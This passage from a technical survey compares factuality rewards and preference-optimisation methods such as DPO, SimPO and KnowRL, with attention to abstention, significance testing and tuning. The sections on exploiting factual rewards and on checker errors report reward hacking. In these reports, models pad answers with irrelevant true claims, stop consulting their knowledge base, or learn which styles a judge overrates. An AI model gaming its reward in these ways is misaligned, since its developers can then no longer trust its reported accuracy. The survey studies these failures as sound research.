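| Correct answers only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| *Enhancing Reliability* | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 10% |
| KnowRL | 2 | 1 | −1 | 67% |
| All-or-nothing check | 1 | 1 | 0 | Never |

A model trained with the all-or-nothing check should therefore decline every question, and again only the KL penalty prevents this. Suppose the starting model answers an easy question correctly 90% of the time, answers wrongly 9% of the time, and abstains 1% of the time. Removing the wrong answers leaves it right 99% of the time. On a hard question, suppose it is right 5% of the time, wrong 80%, and abstains 15%. The filtered model is then right 25% of the time and abstains 75%. The filtered model can abstain only if the starting model sometimes does.

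The training changed when the model chose to answer, with no measurable loss of knowledge. On PopQA, wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8% and abstentions rose to 55.2%, while correct answers fell from about 20% to 18%. On GPQA, wrong answers fell from 50.0% to 28.3% and correct answers from about 49% to 44%. When the researchers told the trained model to guess, it answered 20.6% of PopQA and 48.8% of GPQA correctly, slightly more than before training.

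KnowRL trains the model on examples before reinforcement learning begins. Amatya and colleagues found that without that stage, or at the learning rate in the published code, the model ended up refusing to answer. The published KnowRL model declines most SimpleQA questions, and its reported improvement comes from a score that leaves refusals out.

### A reward for precision, detail and relevance

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They first taught it to reason before answering by fine-tuning it on the most accurate of ten answers to each prompt. Then they trained it with GRPO on about 4,000 synthetic factual questions, using the reward

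F / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to the starting model's, otherwise 0)

where T is the number of claims and F the number that web evidence supports. An answer in the wrong format gets −1. VeriScore normally takes about two minutes per answer, which is far too slow for online training, so they ran its steps in parallel and cut this to less than five seconds.

The 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero, but Amatya and colleagues point out that it also makes the reward favour more claims at the same precision, even when λ is zero. An answer with a single true claim scores 0.5, one with ten true claims 0.91, and one with 30 true claims 0.97.

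The table gives averages over six sets of questions. GPT-4o compared each model's answers with the starting model's.

| Training | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| SFT | – | – | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| SFT, then DPO | – | – | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| SFT, then GRPO: precision only | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| … with detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
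| … with relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| … with both | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| … with both, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The researchers chose the version with relevance but no detail term as their main model. It raised precision by 23.1 points, compared with 22.8 for DPO, and its win rate was 16.6 points higher. Because the researchers had picked the DPO pairs for precision alone, the fair comparison is with GRPO trained on precision alone, which won 43.5% of comparisons, 5.7 points more than DPO. The other 10.9 points came from adding relevance to the reward. A developer could add relevance to DPO as well, with a helpfulness filter like the one in FLAME.

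The win rate also varied widely between question sets. The main model won 65.2% of comparisons on LongFact, but other LongFact questions had served as examples for writing the training prompts. It won 47.1% on the hardest questions in FACTORY and 50.4% on AlpacaFact, a set of real users' questions. AlpacaFact is the closest of the three to ordinary use, and there the judge chose the new answers about as often as the old ones. This is still a good result for a model that makes far fewer unsupported claims.

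### How models exploit factual rewards

In the table, rewarding precision and detail but not relevance gave higher precision and more supported claims than rewarding precision alone, yet the judge rated the answers lower. The researchers read these answers and found many general statements that were true but had little to do with the question.

In an early experiment, a model asked who Leon Wildes was replied that he was an immigration attorney, said it had few details about his work, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law. Suppose it had instead made only three claims about Wildes, one of them true. That answer would earn 1/4, or 0.25, for precision. Adding 30 true statements about immigration law would raise the score to 31/34, or 0.91.

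The relevance term is worth at most 0.1, too little to offset a difference of 0.66. It is about the right size for an ordinary answer. If 30 of 40 claims are true, adding 20 irrelevant truths raises the precision term from 0.73 to 0.82, slightly less than the answer would lose by failing the quality comparison. The reward is therefore weakest at discouraging padding on subjects where few of the model's claims are true, because padding raises the precision term most there.

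Other groups have run into similar exploits. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), which describes a medical model, calls this kind of padding "redundancy-induced dilution" and makes the factual penalty depend on how well the answer performs the medical task. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) rewards both relevance and the share of claims that can be verified, which should discourage vague statements. A model that answers from documents can earn a faithfulness reward by copying them, and *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) reports that common defences against copying only move the problem elsewhere.

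A model that can look things up may also stop doing so during training. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026), customer-support agents trained with a reward that combined precision and coverage nearly stopped consulting their knowledge base. Adding a small bonus for retrieving the right sections, scaled by the answer's precision, led the agents to consult it again and slightly reduced hallucinations, but doubling the bonus made hallucinations more common.

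Chen, Asai and colleagues also tested whether other versions of their reward would avoid these problems. Turning VeriScore into a pass or fail score with a threshold of 50% still harmed the answers. So did rewarding the share of claims that the evidence didn't contradict, which produced accurate but less relevant statements. When the whole-answer checker gave a rating from 0 to 10, the model learned which styles the checker overrated. The method's success seems to depend on both checking the answer as a whole and giving no partial credit.

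### Reasoning models that judges prefer

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues also compared two reasoning models with similar models that answer directly, averaging the results over the same six sets of questions.

| Model | Precision | Supported claims | Win rate against counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 51.4% | 21.9 | – |
| QwQ-32B (reasoning) | 38.3% | 27.3 | 68.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 55.0% | 30.7 | – |
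| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 44.7% | 27.0 | 55.0% |

QwQ-32B made more true claims than its counterpart, so a judge might reasonably have preferred it despite its errors. That can't explain the results on FACTORY, where both models made about nine supported claims per answer. GPT-4o preferred QwQ's answers 75.7% of the time, even though QwQ's precision was 13.9% and its counterpart's was 22.6%. DeepSeek-R1 won slightly more than half of its comparisons despite making fewer true claims and having lower precision.

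This is strong evidence that a judge can prefer the less accurate of two models, but weaker evidence about why reasoning models make more errors. The researchers suspect that reinforcement learning on mathematics and code neglected factuality. But the models in each pair may differ in other ways, and both reasoning models date from early 2025. The Llama model that Meta trained also reasons before it answers and became more accurate, so long reasoning doesn't always cause errors.

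### Attempts to repeat the gains

In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained five models with versions of both rewards and tested them on five sets of long-answer questions. The table shows average precision.

| Model | Before | Precision, detail and relevance | All-or-nothing check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 55.1% | 55.5% | 54.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.2% | 60.3% | 62.7% |
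| Qwen3-14B | 62.7% | 64.9% | 63.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 56.4% | 54.4% | 54.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.9% | 63.0% | 62.6% |

These changes are much smaller than those in the original results. On biographies, Chen, Asai and colleagues raised Qwen3-8B's precision from 23.8% to 54.2% with the all-or-nothing check, while Luo and colleagues saw it fall from 30.7% to 29.6%. Both rewards did make the Llama models' answers more detailed. Llama-3.1-8B's recall, the number of supported claims relative to a target, rose from 67.7% to about 81%. Because precision did not change, each answer also contained more false claims on average.

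The failure isn't conclusive, because Luo and colleagues ran these rewards as baselines for their own method and so had less reason to tune them. Their description of the baselines also doesn't give the KL weight. Their own method uses no reward at first. It labels each step of a model's reasoning as reliable or unreliable, has GPT-5 remove the unreliable content from the answer, and fine-tunes the model on the edited answers. This raised Qwen3-8B's precision to 70.8% and lowered its recall from 79.4% to 73.1%.

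Amatya and colleagues weren't promoting a competing method. They retrained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Meta's reward, and precision rose only from 35.8% to 36.9% on biographies and from 61.9% to 64.7% on AlpacaFact, while the number of supported claims fell. But they ran a tenth of the original training and updated a small added module instead of all the model's weights. The reward stayed flat throughout, so the model had hardly begun to learn from it. The experiment shows that this smaller amount of training doesn't produce the gains, but not that the full training fails.

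The training also had a side effect on SimpleQA. The starting model declined 81% of questions and got 15% wrong. After the full procedure, it declined 41% and got 53% wrong, while the share it got right rose only from 3.4% to 5.2%. The fine-tuning that taught the model to reason before answering probably caused this, since the GRPO stage changed accuracy by less than a point. Meta's six tests wouldn't have detected the side effect because they all ask for long answers.

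Meta's reward doesn't seem to have increased padding, at least in this short run. Amatya and colleagues found true but irrelevant claims in 36% of this model's biographies and attribute this to the reward, which does rise with the number of such claims. But the rate was 36–46% for every method that wrote full answers, so this model was at the bottom of the range.

### Rewarding the points an answer should cover

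Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, had language models write a list of key points for each prompt and rewarded answers for covering them. They tested this reward on Qwen3-4B against others, including an all-or-nothing check. The creative-writing prompts in the last column were unlike the training data.

| Reward | Answers with every factual sentence supported | Key-point score | Factual sentences | Creative-writing win rate |
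|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.4% | 45.9% | 16.0 | 20.8% |
| All-or-nothing support | 41.2% | 33.4% | 11.7 | 10.8% |
| Support, detail and relevance | 30.8% | 41.8% | 19.9 | 20.6% |
| Support, key points and relevance | 27.3% | 49.9% | 24.9 | 29.2% |
| Key points only | 9.7% | 54.6% | 36.0 | 37.6% |

Wang and colleagues' all-or-nothing reward halved the creative-writing win rate, whereas Chen, Asai and colleagues saw almost no change on AlpacaEval 2. One likely reason is that Wang and colleagues' version fails an answer if any sentence lacks support, even if nothing contradicts it, so a true but unusual detail is as risky as a false one. The settings they list also include no KL penalty, which is the only thing that keeps answers informative under such a reward. In early runs on a second model, a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, answers shrank so fast that they added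 a penalty for very short ones.

Much of the gain in fully supported answers may come from shorter answers. If sentences were independent, each sentence from the starting model would have a 91% chance of being supported. At that rate, cutting the answer from 16.0 to 11.7 sentences would alone raise the share of fully supported answers from 21% to about 32%, which is more than half of the improvement.

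The fall in the key-point score is less certain. Most of it comes from biographies written without documents, where Qwen's score dropped from about 39% to 4–5% under every reward, including the one based only on key points. This suggests that the starting model was tested differently. The second model's results don't show this anomaly, but its key-point score still fell from 36.4% to 16.3% under the all-or-nothing reward.

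A reward combining support, key points and relevance improved every measure in the table for Qwen, and every measure except the number of factual sentences for the second model. This is promising, but the reward that did not measure accuracy gave Qwen by far its best creative-writing score and its fewest fully supported answers.

### Errors in the checker

A model trained on a checker's verdicts is also trained on the checker's mistakes. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured this using lists of criteria for medical and scientific answers. When GPT-4o mini judged which criteria an answer met, its scores rose sharply during training, while scores from a panel of stronger models rose much less and then levelled off. Part of the apparent improvement came from answers that only GPT-4o mini accepted.

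The two main experiments guarded against this to different degrees. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used different language models to check claims in training and in the final test, but followed VeriScore's procedure in both. Chen, Asai and colleagues also changed the procedure. In training, an answer failed only if evidence contradicted it, but in the final test GPT-4.1 mini had to find support for each claim. If a model had learned to make false claims too obscure for the saved web pages to contradict, it would have done badly on that test.

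VeriScore errs mostly by rejecting true claims. Two members of Amatya's team checked 300 claims by hand without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. Where the two agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. If the same rates applied to Meta's experiment, the starting model's true precision would be about 63% instead of 45%, and the trained model's about 77% instead of 68%. The gain would shrink from 23 points to 14. It would be smaller still if the model had learned to avoid true claims that are hard to find online.

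Measured accuracy also depends on the evidence used to check it. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about 20 points for every method that wrote full answers, and the ranking of the methods changed.

Human checking would settle some of these doubts. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues did none, citing an estimated cost of $4 per answer. At that price, checking 400 answers, 200 from the model before training and 200 from the model after training, would cost $1,600.

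## Whether differences between methods survive tuning and chance

Most comparisons of preference methods use one training run per method, often with the settings that gave the best result. A method can therefore score higher because it was tuned more or had a luckier run.

A fair test of whether a model loses more knowledge under SimPO than under DPO would start both methods from the same model, use the same preference pairs, and put the same effort into tuning each. It would run each method at several strengths, because a model that barely changes loses little knowledge under any method. It would repeat every run with a new random seed, the number that determines, for example, the order of the training data. It would then plot chat quality against accuracy for every run, to compare accuracy losses at equal gains in chat quality. Published studies tend to meet only some of these conditions.

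### Sampling error in a win rate

AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts, and a different 805 would give a slightly different win rate. For two of their Llama-3-8B-Instruct models, Meng and colleagues report a standard deviation of 1.4 points. If the errors in two scores are independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(1.4² + 1.4²) ≈ 2.0

A difference is significant at the 95% level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, so the scores must differ by about 3.9 points. SimPO's raw win rate was 40.5% and DPO's was 37.9%. If the two models were equally good, chance would produce a gap of 2.6 points or more about 19% of the time.

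The same calculation for all four of their starting models gives a better result for SimPO:

| Starting model | DPO, raw win rate | SimPO, raw win rate | Gap | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 12.5% | 20.8% | 8.3 | 3.1 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 24.9% | 34.8% | 9.9 | 3.7 |
| Llama-3-Base | 15.5% | 20.3% | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 37.9% | 40.5% | 2.6 | 3.9 |

In the three settings where SimPO's lead is significant, its answers were also longer than DPO's, which may have contributed to the lead. But its length-controlled leads, between 3.8 and 6.4 points, would also all be significant if their sampling errors were similar.

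MMLU has 14,000 questions, so a gap of 1.1 points between two models is enough to distinguish from chance. A study can therefore establish a loss of 1.5 points on MMLU while leaving a chat gain of 3 points in doubt. GSM8K has only 1,319 questions and needs a gap of almost 4 points when scores are near 50%, so the 0.9-point difference between SimPO and DPO on Llama-3-Instruct is too small to distinguish from chance.

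### Comparing answers to the same prompts

The calculation above treats the two scores as independent, but both models answered the same prompts. Some prompts are easy for both models and others are hard for both, and this shared variation cancels when we subtract one model's result from the other's on each prompt. If ρ is the correlation between the two models' results across prompts, the standard error of the difference becomes

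√(1.4² + 1.4² − 2ρ × 1.4 × 1.4)

If the correlation (ρ) between the two models' results on individual prompts is 0.5, the standard error of the difference is 1.4 points, and a gap of 2.7 points is significant. SimPO's 2.6-point lead would be significant at a correlation of about 0.55. That correlation is plausible for two models with the same starting point, but checking it requires the results for individual prompts.

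*A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO* (Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues, 2024) also used a reward model to compare the two models' answers directly, partly because a few extreme scores can distort an average. With each method at its best settings, SimPO's answer scored higher than DPO's on 51.1% of prompts and lower on 47.5%.

Neither approach accounts for variation between training runs. With a million prompts, we would be almost certain which of two trained models was better, but training a second model with each method might reverse the ranking.

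### Variation between training runs

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, measured the variation between runs by training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics with DPO and 19 other preference losses, five times each. DPO averaged 49.8% on GSM8K, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points between runs. Every run was tested on the same questions, so this figure leaves out the sampling error from the choice of questions, which is about 1.4 points. Together, the two give a single run a standard error of 2.7 points, so two single runs have to differ by about 7.5 points before the difference can be distinguished from chance.

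Of the 19 other losses, only SimPO differed significantly from DPO, and it was 11.5 points worse. ORPO averaged 4.1 points more than DPO, with a p-value of 0.013, which would be significant in a single comparison. But with 19 independent comparisons, there is a 62% chance that at least one will have a p-value below 0.05 by luck, so Li required a p-value below 0.0026.

Repeated runs are useful only if they differ. Li found that supposedly different runs were identical because of a fault in passing the seed to PyTorch's DistributedSampler, which divides the training data among processors. A researcher who didn't know this could have mistaken the identical scores for perfect reliability. After the fix, DPO's standard deviation on a 3-billion-parameter model was 2.0 points, based on only two runs.

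These figures are for mathematics, and chat scores may vary less. If the standard deviation between runs on AlpacaEval 2 were 1.5 points, two single runs would have to differ by 5.7 points, instead of 3.9, to be distinguishable from chance. SimPO leads in all four length-controlled comparisons. Only one of those leads is that large, but their average of 5.0 points would still be well beyond chance. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation for SimPO's lead in these experiments, but tuning could still explain it.

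### How the choice of settings shapes a result

If researchers try many settings and report the best score, they partly select for luck. If all the settings are equally good and each score has an independent error of 1.4 points, the best of 12 scores will be about 2.3 points too high on average, and the best of 48 about 3.1.

The ranges that Meng and colleagues list give 12 combinations of settings for DPO and 48 for SimPO. Both methods have four learning rates, but DPO has three values of β, while SimPO has two values of β and six margins. The extra attempts could raise SimPO's score by almost a point through luck alone, or by less if the errors are correlated. The gain could be larger if SimPO's additional constant, the margin, allows a real improvement. For the Llama model with ArmoRM's labels, SimPO used a β of 10, which is outside the listed range, so it evidently had some further tuning.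 Researchers can remove the gain from luck by choosing settings on one set of prompts and reporting results on another.

How researchers choose settings also affects how large the trade-off appears. In the SimPO learning-rate sweep, choosing by win rate selects the run that lost the most knowledge, while choosing the best chat model with no loss on MMLU makes chat quality appear to improve with almost no loss of knowledge. If a developer instead stops training once MMLU has fallen by a point, the reported loss will be about a point whatever the method, and the reported chat gain will be what each method achieved by then. This is a reasonable way to compare methods, but it limits losses only on what the developer measures, and the precision of long answers could still fall throughout training.

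Even the better of two datasets can depend on the learning rate. *Tulu 3* (2024), which documents the training of a family of open chat models, reports average scores for a 70-billion-parameter model trained on two mixtures of preference data:

| Learning rate | Mixture 1 | Mixture 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 72.7 | 71.1 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 71.2 | 74.4 |

Holding a setting constant doesn't make a comparison fair, because the result can depend on the value chosen. In this case, the first mixture did better at the higher learning rate and the second at the lower one.

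### SimPO and DPO after tuning by other teams

Ahrabian and colleagues trained Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium with DPO, SimPO and length-normalised DPO, using a large grid of settings for each and about 86,000 GPU hours in total. They scored the answers with a reward model on prompts about helpfulness and safety. At their best settings, the three methods' average scores were within 0.05 points of each other, with DPO at 1.6. SimPO's answers were 23% shorter than DPO's, and its KL divergence from the starting model was 21% lower, even though its loss has no reference model.

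The methods differed more at ordinary settings. When the researchers compared the settings at each method's 75th percentile, DPO's answers beat SimPO's on only 44.3% of prompts. This gap matters to a developer who can do only a few runs. It is partly due to the grid of settings tested, since DPO's values of β ranged from 0.01 to 0.5 and many of its runs hardly improved on the starting model. The researchers didn't test knowledge, but they warn that SimPO's lack of a reference model could harm performance on other benchmarks.

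In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) tried at least six values of β and four learning rates for each method. They used models from the Llama 3 and Mistral families and tested chat with AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. After this tuning, every method did about as well as DPO or worse. The most important factor was whether the loss compares the two answers with each other, as DPO, SimPO and ORPO do, or scores each answer separately. These results are good evidence that many reported advantages over DPO come from unequal tuning, but they cover chat and mathematics, not factual recall.

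*Tulu 3* found SimPO worse than DPO, but its comparison also shows how much the scores depend on settings. All the runs used UltraFeedback and started from the same fine-tuned model. Each score is an average over a broad set of benchmarks.

| Method | Number of runs | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | – | 55.7 |
| SimPO | 2 | 51.8 and 52.9 |
| DPO | 1 | 55.2 |
| PPO | 2 | 54.5 and 55.5 |
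| Length-normalised DPO | 6 | 46.8 to 57.3 |

The developers chose length-normalised DPO because it had the best score. But they tried it six times, more than any other method, and those runs average 54.1, less than DPO's only run. Its best run made one pass through the data and scored 57.3. With three passes and otherwise identical settings, the score fell to 53.4. DPO's only run made three passes, so we don't know whether it would have gained as much from a single pass. The SimPO runs also used batches four times as large, which gave them a quarter as many updates per pass. These experiments were a sensible way to look for a method that works, but they can't establish which objective is best.

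A later experiment on a closely related model measured both chat and knowledge. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT to prefer answers from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to those from a 1.5-billion-parameter one. They used DPO for their main result and then tried SimPO on the same data.

| | Before | After DPO | After SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
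| AlpacaEval 2 | 12.2% | 36.1% | 28.4% |
| MMLU | 66.1% | 69.4% | 67.8% |
| PopQA | 29.6% | 31.7% | 31.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 46.8% | 57.7% | 57.9% |

DPO's leads on AlpacaEval 2 and MMLU are larger than sampling error, while the differences on PopQA and TruthfulQA are not. SimPO did worse at both chat and textbook knowledge, so it didn't trade one for the other.

The results also show no trade-off against the starting model, since both methods raised every score. The improvement on PopQA, which asks about often obscure facts, probably didn't come from learning facts in the chosen answers, because the Qwen model that wrote those answers scored only 15.7% on it. More likely, the trained model became better at recalling or stating what it already knew.

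SimPO's scores on the first three tests lie between the starting model's and DPO's, as we would expect if SimPO had simply changed the model less. Geng and colleagues searched 32 combinations of settings for SimPO, but their highest learning rate was 3 × 10⁻⁷, half what Meng and colleagues used for Llama-3-Base. With a higher learning rate, SimPO might have matched DPO on both measures, or the model might have started to lose knowledge.

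### Plotting chat quality against accuracy

A trade-off curve can distinguish between these possibilities. We plot each training run as a point, with win rate on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. We then discard any point that another run of the same method beats on both measures. The remaining points show the best accuracy the method achieved at each level of chat quality. One method is better than another over the range where its curve is higher. If the curves cross, the choice depends on how much chat quality the developer wants.

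Najafi and Fyshe (2025), in *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation*, drew plots of this kind for DPO, SimPO and their own method, MMPO. MMPO raises the probability of both answers, giving more weight to the better one, and adds a term that widens the gap between them. Najafi and Fyshe trained four models for five epochs at three values of β and tested them after each epoch. Accuracy is the average over ten tests, including MMLU and several tests of common sense and reading. The win rate compares each trained model with the same model before preference training, controls for length, and is averaged over two LLM judges.

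The table gives two points for each method, the one with the highest accuracy and the one with the highest win rate.

| Model and method | Accuracy and win rate at peak accuracy | Accuracy and win rate at peak win rate |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-360M, DPO | 36.6% and 57.1% | 35.0% and 71.8% |
| SmolLM2-360M, MMPO | 36.6% and 66.5% | 36.5% and 67.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, DPO | 47.7% and 46.6% | 43.7% and 51.5% |
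| Llama-3.2-1B, MMPO | 46.7% and 64.0% | 43.9% and 67.3% |
| Llama-3-8B, DPO | 59.2% and 64.0% | 57.4% and 64.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, MMPO | 56.4% and 57.1% | 54.8% and 63.4% |

The amount of accuracy lost for each point of improvement in chat quality varies widely. On the smallest of these models, DPO raised the win rate by 14.7 points and lowered accuracy by 1.6. On the 8-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell by 1.8 points but the win rate rose by only 0.5, which is far too small to distinguish from chance. A developer who picked the 8-billion-parameter model by win rate would have accepted lower accuracy for a gain that may not exist.

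Najafi and Fyshe conclude that MMPO preserves general abilities better. The results for the 1-billion-parameter model mostly support this, but with the 8-billion-parameter model, DPO did better on both measures at both points. The researchers updated only small added modules in the larger model, so either its size or the type of training could explain the reversal. Each point is also the best of 15 checkpoints, so luck probably improved the results somewhat.

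Their plots are further evidence that accuracy at ranking held-out pairs predicts chat quality poorly. This accuracy was always highest at the smallest β, 0.01, yet DPO's win rate at that β on the 1-billion-parameter model fell from about 45% to 12% as training continued.

Gorbatovski and colleagues drew similar curves with KL divergence in place of accuracy. These curves show how much a method changes the model for a given gain in chat quality, and they don't require a knowledge test. But two models with the same divergence may have lost different amounts of knowledge, so measuring divergence can't replace measuring accuracy.

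### Why rankings reverse

Najafi and Fyshe couldn't reproduce SimPO's advantage over DPO, which did better in all their experiments. Their settings may be the reason. They list values of β from 0.01 to 0.5, whereas Meng and colleagues recommend 2 to 2.5 for SimPO. If their code averages over tokens, the gradient at β = 0.5 stays large until the log-probability gap between the answers reaches about 10 per token, roughly four times the gap at normal settings. Their printed formula for SimPO, however, omits the division by length. If their code omits it too, they tested a version that Meng and colleagues had already found to work badly. Either way, their result is weak evidence against SimPO as its developers intended it.

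Li's experiment may have the same problem. Li lists a β of 0.1 and a SimPO margin of 0.5, which give a target gap of 5 per token, compared with at most 0.8 in the main experiments by Meng and colleagues. SimPO scored 10 points below DPO on GSM8K with the 1.5-billion-parameter model but 2 points above it with the 7-billion-parameter one. Li calls this a complete inversion of the ranking. The disappearance of SimPO's deficit is too large to be sampling error, but its 2-point lead on the larger model could be, because a gap of about 2.7 points would be needed to rule that out. Li's other tests give no sign of a general loss of ability. At 1.5 billion parameters, no method changed the average of three science and common-sense tests by more than 0.3 points.

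Adjusting for answer length can also change how methods rank. When Meng and colleagues switched to ArmoRM's labels, DPO and SimPO both had a raw win rate of 47.5%, but SimPO led by 5.5 points with length control because its answers were shorter. They conclude that differences between methods shrink when the starting model and the preference data are good.

The lengths of the training answers may help explain why Geng and colleagues got the opposite result. In their data, the chosen answers averaged 709 tokens and the rejected ones 777, so DPO was unlikely to teach the model to write more, and SimPO's division by length had little bias to correct. Researchers could test this by training models with both methods on pairs matched for length, then on pairs where the chosen answer is longer, using several seeds and learning rates for each.
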